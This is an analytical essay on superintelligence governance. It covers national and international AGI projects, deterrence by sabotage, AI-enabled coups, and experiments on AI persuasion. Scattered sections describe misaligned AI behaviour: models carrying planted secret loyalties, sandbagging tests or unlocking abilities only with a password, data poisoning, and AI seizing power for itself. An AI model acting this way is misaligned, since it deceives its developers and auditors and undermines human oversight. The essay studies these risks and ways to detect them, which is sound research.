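A newer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, spend a cautious decade on alignment and on spreading power widely, and reach superintelligence in 2040. Very rapid economic growth is still expected along the way. Plan A would let general AI advance under supervision, so it gives up far fewer of the benefits than MIRI's plan, which would stop general AI from advancing at all until the danger has passed.

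The two also disagree about using AI to solve alignment. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the pause should by default begin when AI systems are capable enough to take over the work, provided they are also aligned, and end when people hand it to them. The handover should happen while the developer still has some of its lead, because the AIs will need it to proceed safely. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to create. People would also need good grounds for believing either that the systems are aligned or that they can get useful work out of them anyway. If they are wrong about both, the handover will put misaligned systems in charge of the research meant to prevent an AI takeover.

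## National superintelligence projects and deterrence by sabotage

If countries cannot agree on a halt, one of them may try to build superintelligence before the others. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, predicted in a series of essays that the United States would do so. Many later arguments about a government project are responses to those essays.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

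Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* begins with the growth in effective compute. In a summary that Bmann Consulting's *Article* reposts, he estimates that increases in computing power and better algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, together multiplying effective compute about tenfold annually. He also expects companies to find better ways of using their models, and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

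In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that a hundred million automated researchers would make a decade's progress in a year and soon produce superintelligence. He thinks the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. But he argues that AI companies cannot protect their work from Chinese intelligence, so the American lead would disappear as soon as China stole the models. In his view, only the government can provide good enough security, by vetting and monitoring researchers, moving them to secure sites and guarding the data centres. He also argues that no chief executive should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. This last claim is a judgement about who should hold power, while the others are forecasts or claims about security.

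Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that the government will take over superintelligence development whether or not it does the job well. His historical example is the atomic bomb project, which the government handled poorly at first. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government's uranium committee gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and in 1941 it ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. He argues that if the project is coming anyway, the government should start it a couple of years before the intelligence explosion instead of in the middle of it.

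Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts have dates, so some can be compared with events. For example, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him predicting leaks within 12 to 24 months.

| Forecast | Date he gave | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Partly right: AI generally beats experts at optimisation problems but often fails at complicated debugging |
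| Key breakthroughs leak to China | By mid-2026 | Hard to check, because a successful theft may never become public |
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–27 | A congressional commission recommended one in November 2024 |
| AGI | 2027 | Open |
| A government project | 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion | 2028–29 | Open: Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision |
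| Superintelligence | 2030 | Open |

Aschenbrenner's early forecasts have been fairly accurate, but they matter least to his conclusion. Trent Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI would lead to a decade of progress in one year also needs more scrutiny, because it depends on the uncertain returns to research effort. His forecast of a government project is loosely worded. He says the government's relationship with the AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, and if any large defence contract counted, the forecast would almost certainly come true. A stricter test would be his predictions that the leading companies will merge their efforts and that a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

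His argument about command has another problem. He trusts the government with superintelligence because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained government power for centuries. But he also notes that a company's chief executive could seize power without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose AI systems had replaced the generals could similarly seize power without the generals' help.

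### The commission's recommendation

According to MeriTalk, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report of 19 November 2024, published five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which many researchers would call superintelligence.

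Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States needed to be the first mover. He said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. His answer leaves open who would control the resulting systems and what would make the project stop.

Congress can ignore an advisory commission's recommendation. General federal spending on AI research, data centres or military software would not fulfil it, because a government can pay for all of these without trying to build AGI or taking charge of the companies that are trying to.

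### What a national project would have to achieve

Barnett and Scher expect the United States to attempt a project of this kind and think it would be a mistake. They identify seven ways it could fail, which amount to a list of things it has to do:

- stay ahead of China
- keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states
- avoid war, for instance if Russia threatens a nuclear attack to stop an intelligence explosion
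- have enough computing power, and get enough progress out of automated research
- align the AI, even though the work is rushed
- turn superior AI into a decisive strategic advantage, which may be impossible if rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons
- prevent a seizure of power at home without becoming too afraid of abuse to use the AI at all

If the project had a 90% chance of managing each of these, and the chances were independent, it would succeed 48% of the time. The chances are not independent, since a larger lead would leave more time for alignment. Some failures would also be much worse than others. Running out of computing power would waste money and alarm China, whereas building a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. The calculation only illustrates why a government that is good at most of these tasks could still fail overall.

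Several of MIRI's questions concern the size of the project's lead over China. The project will take unnecessary risks if it overestimates China's progress and may pause for too long if it underestimates it. Spies could steal a Chinese model for testing, but its developers might have trained it to perform badly on tests or to reveal its full abilities only to someone with a password. Even without such tricks, nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The size of the lead also determines how long the project can delay for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, and a six-month lead would allow two such delays.

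Barnett and Scher also ask what the decisive advantage would consist of. A project that aimed at one specific capability might need less intelligent AI, and so take less risk, than one that built superintelligence first and later worked out how to use it. For example, AI that could replace ordinary workers might give the United States a large economic advantage without further progress in AI research. After gaining its advantage, the project would need a plan for reaching a world in which the risk of extinction stays negligible from year to year.

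Their last group of questions is about how to leave this path. Leaders would need to decide beforehand what evidence would convince them that the project was too dangerous. One possible test is whether developers can stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules. If they can't, they will probably fail to instil more complicated safety properties too, though success would be much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Someone also needs the authority to stop and a reason to use it, because stopping may mean giving up power. A national project would make stopping easier in one respect, because a government that had already centralized all development would have fewer developers to halt.

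### One project or several

A government could get involved in AI without merging the companies that develop it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several regulated ones. They find it very unclear which would be better overall, but their best guess is that a single project would be worse.

A single Western project would reduce racing among Western companies. But the benefit may be small, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition has some good effects on safety, such as giving each company a reason to scrutinise its rivals' systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could lengthen the American lead and allow a pause just before superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the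 project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough reason for a government project. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the state. But it would also be a more valuable target and attract earlier and more serious attacks. They infer that merging projects is more likely to keep models away from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the means and motive to try harder. The government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. Security experts would have to judge whether that would work, and Hadshar and Davidson say they are not experts. If it would not work, Aschenbrenner's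 case is much stronger.

The argument about power decides the matter for Hadshar and Davidson. Companies competing for customers have to sell their best systems widely and cheaply, while a monopoly could keep them for itself. No other Western company would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and the project would be closely tied to a government led by a single president. A law could require the project to share access and submit to checks, but competition would no longer force it to comply, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring the law once it was powerful enough. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate would care less about concentrated power, but would still have to show that merging reduces the risk of misalignment, which is doubtful if China speeds up in response.

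Some people favour planning for a single project because they think the cost of training makes one inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson answer that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Another argument for inevitability is that whoever automates AI research first may pull so far ahead that competition ends. To prevent this, a government could make the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, a tenfold gap is about a year of progress. If progress became ten times faster, closing that gap would take about five weeks, so a rule that defines the gap in compute would limit the leader's advantage during an intelligence explosion better than one that defines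 it in months. But regulators would have to measure effective compute reliably, and the leader would have a strong reason to understate it.

Between the two extremes, Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project limited to initial training and safety testing. Many private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would preserve most of the market, though the central project would still have the newest models first.

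### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Another way to limit the power of a single project is to give other countries a share in it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) takes as its precedent Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications system. The United States could have built one alone, but it wanted the propaganda victory over the Soviet Union that a jointly owned network would provide. Congress authorised the plan in 1962, the founders signed interim agreements in 1964, and the satellites reached global coverage in 1969.

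The interim agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%. On some matters the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 limited its share to 40%.

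In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turns the precedent into a detailed proposal. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban advanced training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment or the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could block them. China would not be a founder but would be invited to join later. Non-members that stop training advanced models would receive shares, cheap access to AI and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their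 sovereignty.

The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any company would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI closer, which MacAskill accepts because the project would gain a lead that lets it slow down later. To stop the United States from taking over, he proposes putting half of the data centres abroad, giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut them down, and, "if technically feasible", encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders. These protections would need to work against the United States even though it would host the other half of the data centres and probably most of the engineers.

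Intelsat is also a weaker precedent than it looks for a leading country giving up power. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat after 1973 partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. An intelligence explosion could make the leader more dominant every month, leaving it no reason to renegotiate. Allies have more influence this time because the Netherlands makes the machines needed to manufacture advanced chips, but they lose much of it once the United States owns enough chips to build AGI. They would therefore have to negotiate early, when few leaders expect an intelligence explosion and the threat to withhold those machines sounds far-fetched. MacAskill thinks such a project is probably the best feasible option, but he is unsure and does not plan to pursue the work.

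### Deterrence by sabotage

China might not wait for a national or international project to finish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the proposed Manhattan Project self-defeating for this reason. Satellites could easily spot a huge desert facility, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. A superintelligence built there would endanger everyone, including China, if the United States lost control of it, and could let the United States dominate China if it didn't. Either prospect would give the Chinese government a reason to disable the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one.

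If each government expects its rival to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, neither has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state's options for stopping a rival range from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are conspicuous and hard to defend. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could interfere during construction.

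Steady AI progress could give one side a lead that the other finds intolerable, so deterrence would not require an intelligence explosion. But a fast takeoff makes deterrence harder to maintain. As Barnett and Scher point out, a state has to detect a forbidden project and respond before it succeeds. Suppose success takes a year at today's pace, intelligence agencies need three months to notice, and leaders need another month to decide and act. That leaves eight months to spare. If AI research becomes three times faster, the project takes four months, which leaves no margin. If it becomes ten times faster, the project finishes in about five weeks, well before the agencies notice. States could gain time by dismantling data centres or deleting their most capable models, but a rival would struggle to verify that no copy remained.

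MAIM's visibility requirement conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, which calls for security so strong that China can neither steal from the American project nor damage it. Under MAIM, each side must be able to see and disrupt the other's work, but terrorists must not be able to steal it. It isn't obvious that engineers can build defences that stop a criminal group and reliably let a foreign intelligence service through. Even without extra secrecy, a rival may get no warning if small improvements to an existing model are enough to produce superintelligence.

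Each side also has to know which acts will provoke a response. Barnett and Scher say that a red line, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability, must be something a rival can observe and must correspond to the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. But a company can move gradually from one to the other, as Anthropic's figures suggest, and satellite images would not show when people had stopped taking part. A government could therefore cross the line without intending to, or accuse a rival that had not crossed it.

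Mistakes would be serious because sabotage has to happen before the rival project succeeds. A country with nuclear weapons can wait for an attack and still retaliate, but a country that relies on sabotage must act while the evidence is uncertain. It must also be willing to act. Barnett and Scher cite Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea, but each target was either a wartime enemy or a much weaker state. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not. This suggests that leaders may be far more willing to discuss preventive attacks on a major power than to order them.

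*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising because it slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up, but lists military escalation as its first drawback. The risk of escalation could grow over time. Barnett and Scher suspect that states will strengthen their defences after each attack, until no known method of sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, though it might delay the most advanced systems for a while. The delay would still be valuable if governments used it to make AI safer.

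Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want states to develop less violent options, tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, and build data centres far from cities in case an attack happens anyway. They also propose agreements not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Barnett and Scher would go further and have countries monitor each other's AI work, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over each member's territory.

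With these additions, deterrence comes close to the Off Switch that MIRI wants. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because nobody can verify it and militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. The threat of force might address the militaries' incentive. But spies would have to find the same secret projects that treaty inspectors would look for, without any right to enter the buildings.

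## AI-enabled coups

Whoever wins a race to superintelligence could use it against their own country as well as other countries. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI that replaces soldiers and officials could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

### Why coups need many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which commanders take over suddenly, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power one by one. Venezuela became authoritarian through an executive coup, and it is hard to identify the day it happened.

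Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own army, so most will support whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already joined. They capture radio stations and announce a victory, or they call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because nobody can safely find out what the others think.

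But the plotters still depend on people they do not control. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution, so an announcement on the radio would convince few of them. New rulers also need a working economy and civil service. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because much of society had turned against it.

### How AI could remove the limits

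A leader has to earn people's loyalty and keep it, but developers could train AI soldiers and officials to obey one person. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people will want military AI to follow the law. It worries that leaders will use their existing authority to get AI that obeys them anyway. A president, for example, is commander-in-chief, and today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to human operators. A fast takeoff makes this danger worse because weapons would improve so quickly that an army that waited for better safeguards could fall far behind.

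AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their users while working for someone else. Company executives are in the best position to arrange this, particularly once AI has replaced the employees who might notice. The disloyal systems could then pass their loyalty on to the successors they help build, and eventually to military systems. A fast takeoff matters more here because automated research can put a company far ahead of outside auditors and removes the people who see how it trains its models. If progress is slow, many of those people remain, and auditors have tools about as good as the company's own.

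Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy. This risk depends most on the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four months, a lag that would mean a much larger gap in ability if AI research sped up. Davidson told AXRP that AI had become persuasive sooner than he expected, but that strategic planning may take longer because developers can't check a political plan immediately, as they can a computer program.

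### Routes to power

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a coup scenario that doesn't require a brilliant AI strategist. Tension with China leads the United States to deploy military robots in a hurry. The president says they should obviously obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Opponents warn that he could use them for a coup, but he has enough supporters to prevail. He then starts ignoring checks on his power. When people protest, he sends the robots to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. Officials who resist lose their jobs to AI, and it gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop him.

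Other routes depend more on a fast takeoff:

| Route | What it requires | What a fast takeoff adds | What remains if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader commands loyal military AI | Robots in wide use that obey one person | Pressure to deploy before anyone settles the chain of command | Most of the risk |
| Plotters control military AI through hidden loyalties or hacking | Robots in wide use, and a large lead in AI research or hacking | The lead itself, and the chance that one company's AI designs most weapons and repeats the same flaws | Espionage and sabotage of the kind armies already guard against |
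| A company or official secretly builds a force | Automated weapons design and factories | Years of weapons research in months, with few people to notice | Little, because a private army takes many people and a long time |
| A leader removes democratic checks | Loyal AI officials, surveillance or better political advice | Superhuman strategy and persuasion that opponents lack | Most of the risk, since this already happens without AI |

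Secretly building a military force seems the least likely route to a coup. Forethought expects that one project's AI could contribute more thought to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, but someone would still have to build the weapons, and factories take years. Davidson accepts that this route relies on "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

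He knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use them, and it would have to conspire with its competitors, because armies buy from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would have no competitors to persuade. The company would still have a harder task than a president, who can claim in public that his robots ought to obey him. It would have to keep its plan secret, and someone who tests a stored copy of the model five years later could expose the plan. It would also have to control hundreds of different military systems, many of which contractors and the armed forces would inspect.

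Gradually removing democratic checks needs much less new technology. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce obscure laws against opponents. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, as happens in some oil states. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a country might no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to compete with other countries. These changes could do great damage even if they took decades.

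### AI that refuses illegal orders

Forethought's most general recommendation is that AI systems should follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for AI agents that would refuse illegal actions even if those actions served the person giving the order. They base it on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An employee who breaks the law for an employer is still responsible, partly so that employers cannot profit from crimes they delegate. Applying the same principle to a robot army would restore some of the protection against coups that human soldiers now provide.

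Training AI to refuse illegal orders works only if the law forbids the order. The US Constitution separates powers, but its framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and Davidson is not confident that it rules out a robot army that obeys only the president. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws rely on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI systems, and that AI may increasingly take part in writing laws. A leader who can get new laws passed quickly could make an illegal order legal before giving it. Forethought therefore also proposes rules about command. No individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would pass through many officers or need several approvals. A more speculative proposal is to bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens.

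Someone also has to decide what the law means when people disagree about it. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, that person gains enormous power. If they defer completely to a court, its judges could stage a coup. If they rely on their own reading of the text, a lawyer may find a loophole. Davidson suggests having them predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. Forethought's firmest advice is to test systems on as many strange cases as possible before deployment.

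Filan worries that obedience to the law could make countries too stable. The United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson concedes that strict law-following might lock in too much, but points out that an automated army would have to respond to a secession in some way. If California declared independence, the army's AI would support one side, support the other or do nothing, and its earlier training would largely determine which. Courts and legislatures could work out an answer case by case if AI progress were slow, but in a fast takeoff developers might settle it by accident. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls research on such questions, known as legal alignment, an emerging field, so developers have little settled doctrine to use.

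### Looking for hidden loyalties

Rules do not help if a system only appears to follow them. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), define a secret loyalty as a model's undisclosed tendency, deliberately instilled, to advance a particular actor's interests. They report that researchers can already train simple examples that auditors fail to detect when they can only query the model. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is evidence that a model can favour one person, but not that it can plot on that person's behalf.

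The more worrying kind of secretly loyal AI would judge for itself when and how to help its beneficiary. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this but may acquire them soon. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether anyone could build such a system with current methods. This is becoming more of a practical concern for governments, since more than 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily, according to IAPS.

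Auditors' level of access to a model makes a large difference to what they find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had its weights and training data found the goal, while a team that could only query the model did not. Most third-party auditors can only query models. If AI does most AI research, auditors also need to examine a model before the company uses it internally. By the time people usually think of auditing a model, before release or before an army buys it, a disloyal one may have spent months helping to build its successors.

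Kwon and colleagues think secret loyalties are in one respect easier to look for than accidental misalignment, because they have a specific beneficiary. An auditor can check whether the model treats particular people or companies differently, whereas a misaligned AI could pursue almost any goal. But whoever plants a loyalty can prepare the model for tests they know about. Davidson therefore wants experiments in which one team hides a loyalty and another looks for it, varying how much access each team has. The aim is to learn under what conditions the defenders reliably win, so that companies can set up their training to meet those conditions.

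He has also suggested that companies deposit copies of their models with an independent custodian, who could test them again as methods improve. A digital fingerprint would show whether the deposited model is the one in use. The prospect of later testing would deter plotters who expect to need many years, but in a fast takeoff plotters might succeed before the better tests exist. An easier safeguard is to have two companies check each other. One company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could shut it down, so plotters would need to subvert both.

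Filan asked Davidson whether an employee might secretly add a provision against coups to a model. Davidson opposed this, saying that it is too similar to planting a secret loyalty and that companies should make all such tampering taboo.

The coup report has helped create a small technical field. *Why Formation Research is Working on Secret Loyalties* describes how the report came out while that group was choosing a problem to work on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers research that could stop someone from instilling loyalties in a model by tampering with its training data. The work is at an early stage, and nobody has shown that an audit would find a sophisticated loyalty that a well-resourced company had tried to hide.

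### Who should have access

Sharing powerful AI widely would stop a small group from monopolizing it, but would also give it to terrorists and criminals. Forethought tries to reduce this conflict by treating different abilities separately:

- The public should have AI that is good at strategy and general office work, unless releasing it causes serious harm.
- People who defend critical systems should get hacking abilities first, under supervision, and others should get them once the defenders have fixed the worst flaws.
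- Employees and auditors should share access to AI that does AI research.
- Very few people should have AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies should oversee its use.

Most of the benefit of widening access comes from the first few additional people. If only a chief executive can use a system, nobody can check what he does with it. A dozen independent overseers could, and giving them access adds far less risk of terrorism than a public release would. Agency heads may not be independent enough, since a president may be able to dismiss several at once, so the report also recommends access for legislators from all major parties. Giving nobody access would avoid the conflict between preventing coups and preventing terrorism, but only if executives could not get around the restrictions. That is difficult to ensure when companies train "helpful-only" models, versions with few safety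 restrictions, for their own staff.

Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, repeat much of this advice. They want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches, publish key information about how official AI systems should behave, and ensure that civil society groups have AI capable of documenting unlawful uses. In the longer run, they see danger from automated state functions and from people with privileged or secret access to AI, who might, for example, use it to persuade key decision-makers. They also warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power against every company except one it favours.

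A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some people will seize power only if they see an easy opportunity, and that governments cannot unilaterally change their contracts with AI companies. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because Davidson himself told AXRP that a few companies might have little power to bargain with a president who demanded AI without restrictions.

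### How robust democracies are

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He reasons that a few of the necessary steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan working, are each no more than 50% likely. Two steps at 40% each would give 16%. He also wonders whether to raise his estimate, since either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

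Established democracies have a very good record against military coups, but this is weak evidence that even 10% is too high, because the record mostly reflects the behaviour of human soldiers, whom an automated army would no longer need. Their record against executive coups is worse, and Davidson cites Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances. A better reason for optimism is that a democracy would have to allow AI to replace its soldiers and officials. Legislators, judges and generals would all lose power if the new systems obeyed only the president, and they can object while they still have some. Davidson is much more pessimistic about China and Russia, whose leaders already have much of the control they would need.

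### Whether the AI would stay obedient

The risk that AI might pursue its own goals gives a leader reason not to put it in charge of an army, but this protects a country only if the leader recognises the risk. Davidson points out that a president could wrongly believe his AI was aligned and use it to carry out a coup, even if he later lost power to the AI.

Filan argues that a company that planted a secret loyalty in an AI should become more afraid of misalignment, because it would have shown that an AI can hide its goals. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept a one-in-twenty chance that the AI was really working for itself. Davidson replies that passing tests after careful coaching is much easier than deceptively passing a developer's own secret tests without help. A company already willing to deploy the AI everywhere would also have accepted most of the risk. But he agrees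 that a plotter would want to deploy the AI faster than other companies deploy theirs, and that fear of misalignment might prevent this. The fear is most likely to stop cautious executives, who are probably not the ones most likely to attempt a coup.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, but thinks extra work on them may do more good because so few people study them. Someone who fears AI takeover might object that a coup could help by ending the competition between companies that makes AI dangerous. Suppose AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human dictatorship would destroy a tenth of it. If the dictatorship removed the risk of AI takeover, anyone who put that risk above 10% should prefer the dictatorship.

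The assumption that a coup would remove the risk of AI takeover is doubtful. Plotters have to trust AI with the seizure of power, and they cannot easily use people to supervise it, because most people oppose them. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of keeping power for itself, and rule by the plotters would lose a tenth of the future's value. The coup then preserves only 72% of that value on average (0.8 × 0.9), so it is worthwhile only if the risk of AI takeover without a coup exceeds 28%. If the AI does hand power to the plotters, that is some evidence that alignment was going well and that the risk was lower to begin with. Rivalry with other countries could also continue after the coup. The loss of one tenth is only an assumption, and it would be far too low for a cruel dictator who could never be removed.

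Work against one kind of takeover usually helps against the other. Auditors who look for hidden loyalties may also find hidden goals that nobody intended. Records of who uses large amounts of computing power can expose both an executive's secret project and an AI acting without permission. The main exception is the choice between one national project and several, where the two aims may conflict.

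Warnings about AI-enabled coups could be misused. A politician who believes someone will control superintelligence may put his own allies in charge of the AI companies, or speed up development so that his side gets it first. This would be a poor bet for most people, because only one small group can win and allies may betray one another. Davidson avoids the word "coup" in many settings because it sounds like an accusation. He prefers "system integrity", meaning that nobody has tampered with an AI system and it does what its developers claim. Companies can also offer system integrity to their customers as a feature.

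## Collective reasoning and AI tools for better decisions

Legislators, judges and generals can stop an AI-enabled coup only if they recognise it in time, and during an intelligence explosion they would face many other unfamiliar decisions in the same months. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, with a tenth of the usual time to think about each invention.

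AI advisers would help, but less than their speed suggests. Suppose a committee spends 60% of its time gathering and analysing information, and the rest arguing, bargaining and voting. If AI did the gathering and analysis instantly, the committee would work two and a half times as fast. If it had ten times as many decisions to make, it could handle only a quarter of them, and would have to rush the others or leave them to AI.

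### Four kinds of damage

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve people's reasoning on the whole. But under the heading of epistemic disruption, they describe four ways it could make reasoning worse:

- AI could supply anyone with the equivalent of an army of lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, even for a false claim.
- People could react by distrusting all arguments, including sound ones.
- AI could help design ideologies that spread easily and teach believers to explain away contrary evidence. Belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe without any such help.
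- AI research could uncover truths as unsettling as the theory of evolution once was, and institutions could ignore them.

Defenses against persuasion can make distrust worse. Teaching people to doubt fluent arguments would protect them from propaganda, but it might also lead them to dismiss an AI system's correct warning about a new weapon. The evidence is also uneven, since researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, while the worries about ideologies and ignored discoveries rest mostly on historical comparisons.

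### Experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with that group.

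| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and researched them for about 8 hours | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 |
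| AI | Instructions to persuade by providing information | About 12.9 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment's rules probably widened the gap, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with prepared answers might do better.

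The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Accuracy will therefore depend largely on the people who build and deploy the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers could choose which positions their models argue for, which would give developers influence even if everyone had equal access to the models.

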